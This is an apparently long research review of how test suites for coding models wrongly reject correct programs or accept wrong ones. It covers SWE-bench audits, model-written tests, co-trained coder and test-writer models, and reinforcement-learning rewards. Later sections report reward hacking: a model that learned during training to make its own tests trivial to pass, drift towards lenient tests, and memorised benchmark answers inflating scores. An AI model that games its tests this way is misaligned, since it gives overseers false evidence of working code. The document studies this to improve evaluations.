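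Slow programs could still do worse on HardTests because its inputs are larger. But CodeContests+ also has large inputs, and it accepted about 84% to 86% of correct programs in the same comparison. The way He and colleagues sampled programs doesn't help explain the difference either, since oversampling disputed programs probably lowered the recall they measured.

An unusual input doesn't make a correct program fail if the input is valid, the expected answer is right and the time limit is reasonable. In experiments by He and colleagues, adding hacking inputs, which target likely mistakes, barely lowered recall. For both reasons, Cai and colleagues are unconvincing when they suggest that HardTests concentrates too heavily on unusual cases and so filters out valid solutions.

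A more likely explanation is that the two teams judged the outputs differently. HardTests needs its own checker for 25.4% of problems, and Cai and colleagues don't say whether they used those checkers. If they had compared outputs exactly and every correct program had failed on those problems, a recall of 93% would have fallen to about 69%. That is very close to 68.1%, but assuming that every correct program failed is extreme, because some print exactly the same answer as the reference solution.

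The choice of problems may also matter. He and colleagues measured recall only on Codeforces and AtCoder problems, but CodeContests also includes problems from other sites. For several smaller sites, HardTests takes its reference solutions from the older dataset TACO, whose programs He and colleagues rate as medium or low in reliability. Wrong expected answers could be more common for problems from those sites. Cai and colleagues don't state which problems they used for HardTests, so we can't tell how much this contributes.

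The higher figures are reasonable estimates for Codeforces and AtCoder problems when the tests are run with HardTests' own checkers. Recall may not be above 90% on problems from other sites or without those checkers. Running both teams' suites on the same programs with the original checkers would settle most of the disagreement.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

Developers' own tests can reject correct patches too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) gives this as one of two reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark. Three experts reviewed each candidate task when OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but they missed many problems.

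For the new audit, OpenAI chose 138 of the 500 tasks because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of those 138 tasks.

| Flaw | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require particular implementation details | 49 | 35.5% |
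| Tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other problems | 7 | 5.1% |
| Total | 82 | 59.4% |

One task with the first flaw comes from Pylint, a tool for analysing Python code. The task is to make diagrams include the data types that programmers have written in their code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the developers created for their fix but which isn't mentioned in the issue describing the task. A patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before the tests check the diagrams.

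A task from the mathematics library SymPy has the second flaw. The developers' pull request fixed three issues with one function, but the task describes only one of them, a missing solution to certain equations. Models often fixed that issue correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had found difficult. Wu and colleagues note that estimating the rate for the whole benchmark would require a representative sample. If the engineers' judgments are right, at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (16.4%) are flawed.

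OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on benchmark tasks or their solutions. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference patch or specific details of the task description for at least some tasks. Contamination makes overfitted tests especially misleading, because a model that has memorized the developers' patch can supply a function name that nobody could infer from the issue. In one Django task, the tests require a setting called `edit_only`, which GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes.

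GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 96.2% on the benchmark, failing only 19 tasks. It must therefore have passed at least 63 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve fairly. It may have guessed some of the missing details, but memorization is a more plausible explanation for so many passes.

#### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter first flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated these tasks in their repositories, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task.

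The agents and researcher identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%), and the engineers identified 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so there could be more broken tasks among them.

The faults include overly strict tests, tests that check too little, misleading descriptions, and descriptions that omit necessary requirements. The engineers and the agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. This was the most common label among the engineers for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and among the agents for 4.1%.

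An independent audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-bench Pro tasks, which drew on analyses by Claude, found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, was to let users register with an invitation and no email address. Both relevant tests still supplied an email address, so a patch could pass without adding the new feature.

The different methods may explain why this audit emphasized lenient tests more. OpenAI's filter examined models' attempts and records of their failures, which are a good way to find tests that are too strict. A lenient test lets a wrong patch pass, so it leaves no failure to investigate. A random sample doesn't have this bias, though 100 tasks are too few for a precise estimate.

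### How tests can be too strict and too lenient at once

A benchmark can be too strict in some ways and too lenient in others. One task may have a test that requires a function name missing from the task description, while another has a test that never exercises the requested feature. Both faults can also occur in the same task, as when a test requires the exact wording of an error message but uses only one kind of input.

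A single wrong expected answer can make a test reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones. In a SWE-bench Pro task from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, the operator "is not one of" wrongly behaved like "is one of". The developers later fixed this, but the benchmark uses tests from before the fix. One test checks whether 3 "is not one of" 5, 3.14159 and 4. The right answer is "true", but the test expects "false", so a correct patch fails and a patch that keeps the bug can pass.

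These errors can partly cancel out in a benchmark score. If a model solves 60 of 100 tasks, and the tests reject 10 of its correct patches but accept 10 wrong ones, its score is still 60%, even though one verdict in five is wrong. Training that rewards accepted patches would still reward the 10 wrong ones and fail to reward the 10 correct ones.

Adding tests can make such a suite accept fewer incorrect patches, but it can't stop the suite from rejecting correct ones. That requires changing or removing the faulty tests, correcting how the suite judges outputs, or adding missing requirements to the task description.

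### Reducing false rejections

The evidence for checkers is clear. Cai and colleagues found that using checkers raised the true positive rate on every dataset they compared, while slightly lowering the true negative rate. The evidence for validators, which remove invalid inputs, is mixed. In the study that introduced CodeContests+, invalid tests seem to have made thousands of the original CodeContests suites unusable. But Cai and colleagues found that CodeContests+, which validates its inputs, had a true positive rate only 0.5 percentage points higher than that of CodeContests when CodeContests+ ran each command once.

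Overfitted tests are harder to find automatically. SWE-ABS already includes two steps for removing them:

1. A language model looks for demands specific to the reference patch, such as a fixed error message, and rewrites the test to check the issue itself. The reference patch must still pass.
2. If a test rejects a variant that three models have judged equivalent to the reference patch, a model relaxes the test.

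The 53 tasks with overfitted tests apparently remained after both steps, so people still needed to read the tests. One likely weakness is that variants of the reference patch often keep its function names and overall structure. They would therefore pass a test that rejects solutions organised in another way, like the one in the Pylint task.

SWE-bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each task, including details of the developers' implementation. This can prevent a program from failing because it doesn't use names that the model couldn't have known. But Wu and colleagues point out that it also changes the task, because the model no longer works from the issue alone. The independent audit found that these lists often include many details that the tests don't check.

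Running the suite on several correct solutions is a more direct check, and it can reveal any of the five causes, including a tight time limit. If a suite accepts all of *k* randomly chosen correct programs, we can be 95% confident that it rejects fewer than about 3/*k* of all correct programs. This upper limit on the false negative rate is about 10% for 30 programs and 1% for 300.

A small sample can give a misleading rejection rate. PATCH-SIM, an older method, judges patches by comparing how a program runs before and after the change. It accepted all 29 correct patches generated by repair tools in one experiment, but rejected 16 of 194 developers' patches (8.2%) in another. Accepting 29 out of 29 is compatible with a rejection rate of 8%, even before allowing for differences between the two groups of patches.

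When a repository issue has only one accepted fix, patches from coding agents could supply additional correct solutions, as long as someone checks them independently of the existing tests. The patches should also differ in behaviour wherever the task allows a choice because, as Wu and colleagues note, patches that are written differently but behave the same reveal much less about a test.

Wu and colleagues recommend reporting how many correct patches a suite keeps, how many wrong ones it rejects, and how many bugs end up with a correct fix. In a comparison covering ten repair tools, filtering with PATCH-SIM reduced the number of cases in which the top-ranked patch was correct from 176 to 127. This loss would not appear in a count of rejected wrong patches. With a newer filter, PRISM, the number was 185.

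They also advise keeping undecided cases separate. In the PatchDiff study's sample of 77 patches, the share of wrong patches could be from 29% to 95%, depending on how one counts the 51 uncertain cases.

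## What goes wrong when models write the tests that grade models?

In much of this research, language models write both the programs and the tests that grade them. A model can give a test the wrong expected answer, or copy a mistake from the code it is testing. It can also overlook the same cases as the model that wrote the program. If developers train the two models together, the training may favour tests that are easy to pass.

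### Wrong expected answers

A model that writes a complete test has to choose an input and also work out the right output, which is usually harder. Huang, Qing and colleagues (2024) needed many tests for each of the 1,000 LeetCode problems in *EFFIBENCH* to measure how fast programs run. They judged that complete tests written by models such as GPT-3.5 were too inaccurate and too expensive, so they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write an input generator for each problem and paired each problem with a human-written solution.

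Small models still get many expected outputs wrong. In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave two models contest problems and asked for up to three complete tests at a time. They compared each expected output with the outputs of several accepted human-written programs, and counted only inputs on which all the programs agreed. The table shows how often the models' expected outputs matched.

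| Problems | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| 142 problems used while developing the method | 44.2% | 58.9% |
| 114 other problems | 27.8% | 50.1% |

On the 114 other problems, only 2.5% and 5.1% of attempts produced a set in which every test passed this check. Larger models would surely do better, and Qwen3.5 ran with its extended reasoning switched off. But the problem doesn't seem to disappear with size. In the SWEPatchTest study of repository tasks, test suites written by GPT-5.6 Sol accepted only half of the correct patches, probably in part because some tests expected the wrong results.

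When models write tests, their mistakes are mostly in the expected outputs. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation*, classified the incorrect tests that GPT-4 wrote from HumanEval's task descriptions. The expected output was wrong in 99.3% of them, and the input was wrong in 0.7%.

High accuracy in a test's expected outputs can also mean that its inputs are too easy. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) found that models choosing their own inputs tended to pick easy ones, so the expected outputs were often right but the tests seldom exposed a bug. When asked for tests that a given faulty program would fail, the models chose inputs more likely to expose bugs but got more of the expected outputs wrong.

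#### Is one reference solution enough?

The usual safeguard is to have the model write only the test input and to run a reference solution to get the expected output. This removes the model's calculation errors, but an invalid input still makes a bad test. Liang and colleagues measured how much harm invalid inputs can do.

They started with up to three inputs from one request to a model, added six mutated versions, and ran one accepted program to get the expected outputs. They then chose up to three tests that together rejected the most wrong programs, and scored those tests on a separate group of wrong programs. On the 114 problems, the mutated inputs appeared to raise the share of wrong programs caught by 11.6 percentage points with one model and 12.6 with the other.

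The researchers then ran the selected inputs on the remaining accepted programs and dropped every test on which any of them failed or disagreed. After this, the gains shrank to 2.1 and 2.2 points, and they disappeared on the development problems.

The selection rule explains most of this. Programs often disagree on invalid inputs, so picking the tests that reject the most programs favours invalid ones. Two doctoral students in software engineering reviewed 300 of the inputs on which accepted programs had disagreed, without knowing how any program had behaved. They agreed that about 94% were invalid and 3.6% were valid, after adjustment for how the sample was drawn.

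Comparing several accepted programs is therefore a good way to filter tests, though it discards a few legitimate ones. Asking the model for more inputs also worked better than mutating the ones it had already written. With the same number of candidate inputs, the newly requested ones caught 6.0 to 18.8 percentage points more of the wrong programs after filtering.

### Tests that copy a mistake from the code

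Coding assistants often write a function before its tests. Suppose a model reads HumanEval's faulty date function, which rejects the 31st of every month. It could treat this as the intended behaviour and write a test that requires 12-31-1999 to be invalid, which the faulty function would pass and a correct one would fail.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how common this is. They used tasks from HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench, a benchmark of 1,140 harder tasks that use Python libraries. Five models each wrote ten programs per task. From the programs that ran normally but gave wrong outputs, the researchers dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's tests, then chose the one with the fewest failures for each task.

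The models then wrote tests under different conditions. A test counted as detecting the fault if the faulty program failed it and the reference solution passed. The tests detected about 25% of the faults when the model saw only the task description in a fresh session, but only about 14% when the faulty program came earlier in the same conversation, as if the model had just written it.

The table gives the loss for each model, in percentage points, compared with tests written from the description alone.

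| Model | Description and faulty code in one request | Faulty code earlier in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Once the models had the code, they made little use of the description. Removing it lowered scores by only another 1.9 points on average, which could be due to chance.

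Konstantinou and colleagues tried three prompts meant to make the models reason more carefully. One asked for a summary of the code first, another asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the last told the model to question and correct its own tests. Fault detection remained 15.5, 13.4 and 13.4 points below the result with the description alone, and none of the prompts improved on just showing the code. Self-questioning did make the suites larger, but Claude Haiku 4.5 detected fewer faults with the 7,789 tests it wrote that way than with the 4,374 it wrote from the descriptions.

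The missed detections seem to come from the tests' expected outputs rather than their inputs. Line coverage was above 92% in all but one of the 35 combinations of model and method. Inputs in suites written from the description alone were often the least likely to make the faulty program behave differently from the reference solution, yet these suites detected the most faults. When models had seen the code, their tests often triggered the faulty behaviour but gave an expected output that didn't expose it.

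Tests written from a vague description alone detected more faults than tests written from the full description and the faulty program. On MBPP, the difference was 10.6 to 14.0 points across three deliberately weakened versions of each description.

The 25% figure is low partly because the chosen faults are subtle, so it doesn't mean that model-written tests catch only a quarter of ordinary mistakes. The five models are also smaller or cheaper than the leading ones, which might be better at detecting when code doesn't match its description.

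#### The earlier study

Huang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2024, using 11 models and 470 tasks from HumanEval, MBPP and APPS. The table averages their results over the three benchmarks. A test counts as correct if the reference solution passes it. The last column shows the share of faulty programs, from a separate set, that the correct tests detected.

| What the model saw | Tests that were right | Faulty programs detected |
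|---|---|---|
| Description only | 72.4% | 40.6% |
| Description and correct code | 73.9% | 47.4% |
| Description and incorrect code | 47.1% | 38.1% |
| Correct code only | 62.3% | 35.5% |
| Incorrect code only | 47.0% | 23.3% |

Adding incorrect code to the description lowered the share of correct tests by 25 percentage points but lowered detection of faulty programs by only 2.5. For the faulty program the model had seen, detection fell by 5.7 points. Both drops in detection are smaller than in the 2026 study, probably because Huang and colleagues picked faulty programs at random. A program with an obvious bug fails many tests, so a suite can lose several good tests and still catch it.

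The loss of accuracy is the more serious result for grading, because a test suite in which half the expected answers are wrong will reject nearly every correct program.

The models were misled less by incorrect code they had written themselves. Replacing correct code with incorrect code reduced test accuracy by 8.5 points when the model had written both versions, and by 17.1 points when the code came from elsewhere. Huang and colleagues also tried 41 functions from real software projects, where detection fell from 13.5% with correct code to 7.1% with incorrect code. They started with 993 tasks and kept the few for which some model wrote a usable test, so these percentages are rough.

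#### Faults that tests protect

A common rule in automatic test generation makes copying worse. The tool runs new tests on the current code and repairs or discards any that fail. If the current code has a bug, this removes the tests that would have found it.

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) studied how often model-written tests enforce faulty behaviour in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three large Python projects. They planted small faults in 145 past pull requests, using only faults that the project's own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests for each faulty change, with up to six rounds of revision to make them pass. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests required the faulty behaviour, while only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed it.

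After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the tests that passed only when a fault was present still did so. A developer who fixes such a fault will see a test fail and may think the fix is wrong.

The simplest safeguard is to have the model write the tests before it sees any code. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) found that when models wrote expected results from requirements alone, the results agreed with the requirements more often than with the program being tested.

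A model writing repository tests usually needs to see some code, because the tests have to call the project's functions. It can be shown the reference patch but not the patch being graded, as in SWE-ABS. Discarding tests that fail on the reference patch is then reasonable, because that patch is supposed to be correct. The tests may still overfit the reference patch.

### Blind spots that two models share

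Hiding the code from the test writer doesn't help if the test writer would have made the same mistake. Suppose a task asks for numbers to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up. Python's built-in `round()` turns 2.5 into 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. A model that misses this will use `round()`, and a similar model may test the program on 2.3 and 2.8 but never on 2.5. A reference solution would give the right answer for 2.5, but it can't expose the bug if no test uses an input like that.

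A test writer that shares the program writer's oversights can let through far more wrong programs than an equally good one whose oversights are independent. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs, 200 of them wrong, and the tests accept all 800 correct ones. If the tests miss 5% of the wrong programs, 10 get through, and 98.8% of the accepted programs are correct. Now suppose the test writer shares the misreading or oversight behind half of the wrong programs. Even if its tests catch the other half, 100 wrong programs get through, and only 88.9% of the accepted programs are correct.

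If the model writes the expected outputs too, a shared misreading can also make the tests reject correct programs, so the true result could be worse.

#### The LeetCode recheck

Ma and colleagues, who developed SAGA to learn from human solutions and mistakes, looked for such blind spots by submitting model-written solutions that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode's judge. It rejected 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. They also mapped the errors in wrong programs and found that models' errors formed tight clusters, while human errors were spread widely.

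Ma and colleagues conclude that model-written tests reflect the habits of the models that write them. The LeetCode result doesn't establish this, because tests that were simply weak would produce the same result. LiveCodeBench relies on generated inputs with answers from a reference solution, and random inputs miss many rare bugs and slow programs, no matter who wrote the code. If a model's tests shared its blind spots, they would miss its own kind of mistake more often than equally subtle mistakes by others.

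Their other comparison points in the opposite direction. Tests made mainly from model-generated material missed bugs in human-written programs much more often than bugs in model-written ones. That could be because human mistakes are more varied, or because the human programs in the sample were closer to being correct. Either way, the result is evidence that the tests miss bugs, but not that they are especially likely to miss bugs in model-written programs.

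They also report that models' solutions did substantially better on tests written by the same model than on AtCoder's official tests. This could be because a model's tests miss the same mistakes its solutions make, but the tests were also weak in general, often catching fewer than 60% of incorrect programs written by people.

If a suite will grade only model-written programs, it matters little if it misses typically human mistakes. Clustering can even help, because one test aimed at a common mistake may catch many programs, as happened with the reduced HumanEval+ suites. But clustering also makes each gap in the suite more serious, since every program with the same missed mistake will pass.

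#### When more tests make the choice worse

Shared errors matter even more when there is no reference solution and a program wins by passing the most model-written tests. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this method succeeds. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. The outcome then depends on three probabilities:

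- *p* is the share of tests that are correct.
- *a* is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- *b* is the chance that a wrong program passes a wrong test.

A correct program passes a share *p* of the tests, and a wrong program passes *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The difference is

μ = *p*(1 − *a*) − (1 − *p*)*b*

If μ is positive, a correct program becomes almost certain to beat a wrong one as the number of tests grows. If μ is negative, adding tests makes the wrong program more likely to win.

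Suppose half of the tests are wrong and wrong programs pass 40% of the correct tests. If the errors in programs and tests are unrelated, a wrong program will rarely give the same wrong answer that a wrong test expects. With *b* = 0.1, μ is 0.25, so the method works despite the bad tests. If programs and tests often reflect the same misreading of the problem, *b* might be 0.7, and μ falls to −0.05. Problems with yes-or-no answers also raise *b*, because only one wrong answer is possible.

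*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) points out that CodeT, an early system that ranks programs with model-written tests, also relies on the assumption that errors in programs and tests are uncorrelated.

*CoSPlay* (2026) improves programs and tests together without a reference solution, and tries to reduce false agreement between them. It rewrites tests that very few programs pass, since the test and those programs may be wrong in the same way. It replaces tests that don't distinguish between programs, but treats a test that every program fails more cautiously, because the test may be wrong or may have exposed a bug that all the programs share.

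#### Other models and human bugs

Using a different model family to write the tests should reduce shared errors, just as mixing random inputs from two models helped Ma and colleagues. But different families still share some errors. *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* cites a study in which wrong answers that fooled one language-model judge also fooled judges from other families. Those judges had no reference answers and didn't run tests, so the overlap may be smaller for programs. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, human programmers working separately also made some of the same mistakes.

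Human bugs are mistakes from outside any model family, and removing them from SAGA made its test suites clearly weaker. But SAGA's scores are based on wrong human programs, so they don't show how much human bugs help catch the mistakes that models make.

### Training the coder and the test writer together

Some developers train one model, or a pair of models, to write both programs and tests. The test writer learns from the programs which mistakes are common, and better tests help pick out better programs. This training can fail if the reward is badly designed.

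If a model is rewarded whenever programs pass its tests, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write trivial tests, such as one that asks for the sum of an empty list. If the reward for writing programs also depends on passing those tests, easy tests raise both rewards. Rewarding the model for every program that fails its tests instead encourages incorrect tests, since a test with a wrong expected answer can fail every program.

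Wang and colleagues' system, CURE, avoids both problems by using the ground-truth tests that come with each coding task. One model writes 16 programs and 16 new tests per task. A program's reward is the number of ground-truth tests it passes. The model's own tests don't affect that reward, so easy tests can't raise it directly.

CURE treats a program as correct if it passes all the ground-truth tests. It scores each new test as follows:

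1. If every correct program passes the test, the score is the number of wrong programs that fail it.
2. If any correct program fails the test, the score is minus the number of wrong programs that pass it.

The table applies this to an invented batch of 6 correct and 10 wrong programs. The simpler reward is 1 if all the correct programs pass and 0 otherwise.

| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Simpler reward | CURE's score |
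|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 6 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Right and demanding | 6 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| Arbitrary wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer that matches a common bug | 0 | 7 | 0 | −7 |

The simpler reward gives the trivial test as much credit as the demanding one. CURE gives the trivial test a score of zero, and because training compares scores within a batch, the trivial test is at a disadvantage whenever another test scores above zero.

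Wang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model with each reward. Wrong programs passed 42.2% of the correct tests under the simpler reward and 36.5% under CURE's. They also passed 14.7% of the wrong tests under the simpler reward and 9.1% under CURE's. The simpler reward therefore led to moderately more lenient tests, but even CURE's individual tests are far from strict.

In the full training run, the share of the model's tests that were correct rose from 20.7% to 82.3% on a set of Codeforces problems. Its programs solved only 12.1% of those problems, up from 7.3%, so it must have chosen many test inputs whose answers it could work out without solving the whole problem. The tests weren't all trivial, though, since using 16 of them to choose among 16 programs gave a correct program for 25.9% of the problems, about twice the rate for a single attempt.

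#### What keeps the tests honest

CURE needs no reference solution, but it depends on the ground-truth tests, which limits what its test writer can learn. If those tests miss a bug, CURE counts the faulty program as correct. A new test that exposes the bug then appears to reject a correct program, so it can't earn a positive score. The score also can't distinguish a demanding test from one with a wrong expected answer if all 16 programs in the batch are wrong.

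Later systems have similar anchors. CoVer, the system in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, scores a test by how much its results show about which programs are correct, as judged by ground-truth data. A test that every program passes gets no reward because it doesn't help distinguish correct programs from wrong ones. A test that only wrong programs pass would be very informative, since reversing its verdicts would give the right verdicts. CoVer therefore also requires that better programs tend to pass.

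UTRL trains a test writer and a coder against each other. As *RM-RF* (2026) describes it, the test writer learns to write tests that catch the coder's bugs, while the coder learns to write programs that pass. This rewards strict tests, but a test with a wrong expected answer would also fail a correct program. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a survey, notes that UTRL still uses reference programs during training.

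*ATGen* (2025) trains only the test writer, with GPT-4o mini supplying faulty programs. It gives equal weight to stating the correct expected output, exposing a bug and following the format. A reference solution checks the expected outputs, and human-written tests confirm that the programs are wrong.

A sound reward may not be enough by itself. In *Survive or Collapse* (2026), a model proposed short programs and inputs, and a solver learned to predict the output. When the researchers removed the gate that controlled which proposed tasks entered the training data, training collapsed irreversibly under every reward they tried. The result suggests filtering out bad tests as well as giving them low scores, although predicting outputs is a different task from writing tests.

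#### Is deliberate leniency real?

None of these studies shows a test writer deliberately making tests easier to help a coder. CoVer calls the drift towards trivial tests "permissiveness collapse", and the comparison in CURE shows a mild form of it. Neither requires any intention to help the coder, because the simpler reward is as high for an easy test as for a demanding one.

Lenient tests caused by a poor reward are already a problem, but deliberate leniency towards another model is a concern for the future. The nearest observed case is in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), where researchers deliberately let a model edit its own tests during training, and it learned to make them trivial to pass.

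### Measuring the test writer on labelled programs

Developers can look for all four problems by running the tests on programs independently known to be correct or wrong. Wrong expected answers make the suite reject correct programs, while copied mistakes, shared blind spots and lenient tests make it accept wrong ones. The wrong programs should include some written by the model that the suite will grade, since mistakes by people or older models may not reveal a blind spot that this model shares with the test writer. Repeating the check during joint training would show whether the tests are becoming easier.

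The programs used to score the tests must be different from those used to improve the tests. Liang and colleagues split the wrong programs for each problem in half, chose tests with one half, scored them on the other, and then swapped the halves.

Another experiment tested whether a model learns from being told which wrong programs its tests have caught. The model got this information over two further rounds. In a control, it got the same amount of information, but with the links between inputs and caught programs shuffled. On the 114 problems, true feedback was 0.1 points better than shuffled feedback with one model and 0.5 points worse with the other.

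On 138 further problems, true feedback was ahead by 2.0 and 0.3 points. With equal numbers of usable tests, the differences became −0.3 and 0.8, both small enough to be due to chance. For these small models, most of the change over several rounds seems to come from the repeated attempts and the form of the conversation rather than the details of the feedback. The model saw only anonymous labels for the wrong programs, so a stronger model with fuller error reports, such as GPT-5 in CodeContests-O, may learn more from its feedback. Shuffling that feedback in the same way would show how much the details matter.

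## Does training against stronger tests produce better coding models?

Models trained against stronger tests have usually been somewhat better than models trained against weaker ones. The measured gains range from almost nothing to about seven percentage points. The most carefully controlled experiment showed almost no gain, but it used small models and short, easy tasks.

### How a test suite becomes a reward

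Most of these experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. A training step works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of programs for one problem, often eight.
2. The test suite runs on each program. A program that passes every test earns a reward of 1, and any other program earns 0.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average reward from each program's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the program's advantage.
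4. The software adjusts the model so that programs with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely.

If four of the eight programs pass, each passing program has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is 2.65, so a rare pass has a larger effect. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

A wrong program that passes gets the same advantage as a correct one. If it is the only program in its group to pass, training reinforces it most strongly. Zhang took programs that passed the original tests of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python tasks, and ran them on a larger generated suite. In about 12% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the larger suite. Some of those programs were probably correct, since only about half of such rejections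 in the study could be verified as justified.

### When most rewards go to wrong programs

The share of rewards that goes to wrong programs is one minus the suite's precision, and it rises as correct programs become rarer. Suppose a suite accepts every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If 10 of 1,000 programs are correct, the suite accepts those 10 and about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so 83% of the rewards go to wrong code. The table gives the share for other cases.

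| Programs that are correct | Suite accepts 5% of wrong programs | Suite accepts 1% of wrong programs |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 2% |
| 10% | 31% | 8% |
| 1% | 83% | 50% |

A test suite that seems strict on problems of average difficulty can give most of its rewards to wrong programs on the hardest ones. In the HardTests paper, He and colleagues found that about 4% of the Qwen2.5-Coder-7B programs accepted by TACO's tests were wrong on the easiest of four difficulty levels, compared with 82% on the hardest. The HardTests suite reduced the figure for the hardest level to 44%, a large improvement, but nearly half of the rewards there still go to wrong code.

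Training can also raise the false positive rate even if the tests stay the same. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 10 are correct, 5 are wrong but pass, and 85 fail. The suite accepts 5 of the 90 wrong programs, or 5.6%. If training triples the number of both correct programs and wrong ones that pass, the model will write 30 correct programs, 15 wrong ones that pass, and 55 that fail. The suite now accepts 15 of the 70 wrong programs, or 21%. The false positive rate measured before training would therefore understate the rate after it, even though a third of the rewards go to wrong code in both cases.

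It is unclear how large this effect is in practice. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards and found that nearly all published error rates were measured on a fixed set of outputs. In Zhang's experiment, the share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite stayed at about 15% throughout training. But that share would also stay constant in the example above, so a constant share doesn't rule out a rising false positive rate.

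### Random errors and repeated errors

Training can still work when most of the rewards go to wrong programs. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, model GRPO mathematically for a verifier that makes random errors. They find that the direction of learning depends only on

*J* = true positive rate − false positive rate

If *J* is positive, correct programs receive rewards more often than wrong ones and gradually make up more of the model's output. If *J* is zero, the model doesn't improve on average, and if *J* is negative, it gets worse. In the example with 10 correct programs in 1,000, *J* is 0.95. Wrong programs receive most of the rewards only because there are so many of them, and each one is very unlikely to receive a reward.

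In the simplest version of the model, the share *p* of wrong programs changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = −η (*J*/σ) *p*²(1 − *p*)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Random errors mostly slow learning down, so halving *J* means that training takes about twice as long. Difficulty has a much larger effect. With *J* at 0.95 and no correct programs rejected, the equation gives progress about 300 times slower when 1% of programs are correct than when half are. If the model never writes a correct program, training can't make one appear.

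Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards of a 3-billion-parameter model that was learning to write Python. The model's accuracy on new problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also found that code training tolerates considerable error. Randomly flipping up to 15% of test results lowered scores by less than two points when the flips affected all the programs in a group together. According to Gupta and Joshi, flipping just 10% of results for individual programs lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

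Real test suites make the same errors every time, though, so when a wrong program passes, training reinforces it as much as a correct one. If the 50 wrong programs that pass in the example always pass, and training makes all 60 accepted programs more common at the same rate, the model will end up passing the tests almost every time, but its code will usually be wrong.

The outcome could be better or worse than that. In the mathematical model, the initially most common approach gradually replaces others that earn the same reward. If the 50 wrong programs all share one mistake, that mistake is likely to prevail, but if each makes a different mistake and the 10 correct programs share a method, the correct method could prevail.

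### Same problems, different tests

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems, once with TACO's tests and once with HardTests. They also fine-tuned the model to imitate fixed sets of its own solutions, with one solution per problem. One set contained solutions that passed HardTests, one contained solutions that failed, and one contained solutions chosen at random. The table shows how often each model solved a problem in one attempt and in at least one of ten attempts.

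| Training of Qwen3-4B | One attempt | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, TACO tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, HardTests | 39.4% | 64.8% |
| Fine-tuning, accepted solutions | 36.0% | 60.0% |
| Fine-tuning, random solutions | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Fine-tuning, rejected solutions | 34.0% | 54.9% |

The evaluation had only 105 problems, so each is worth about one percentage point. With one attempt per problem, training on HardTests improved the original model's score by the equivalent of one problem. With ten attempts, the model trained on HardTests led the one trained on TACO by about eight problems, which is more convincing but could still be chance if each model solved many problems that the other missed. He and colleagues also used the best version of each model from the first 100 training steps, so the results are weak evidence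 about longer training.

Fine-tuning lowered the one-attempt score even when every training solution had passed the tests. Training on randomly chosen solutions lowered it slightly more than training on rejected ones, which is odd because some of the random ones had passed. Differences of about a point in this table are probably noise.

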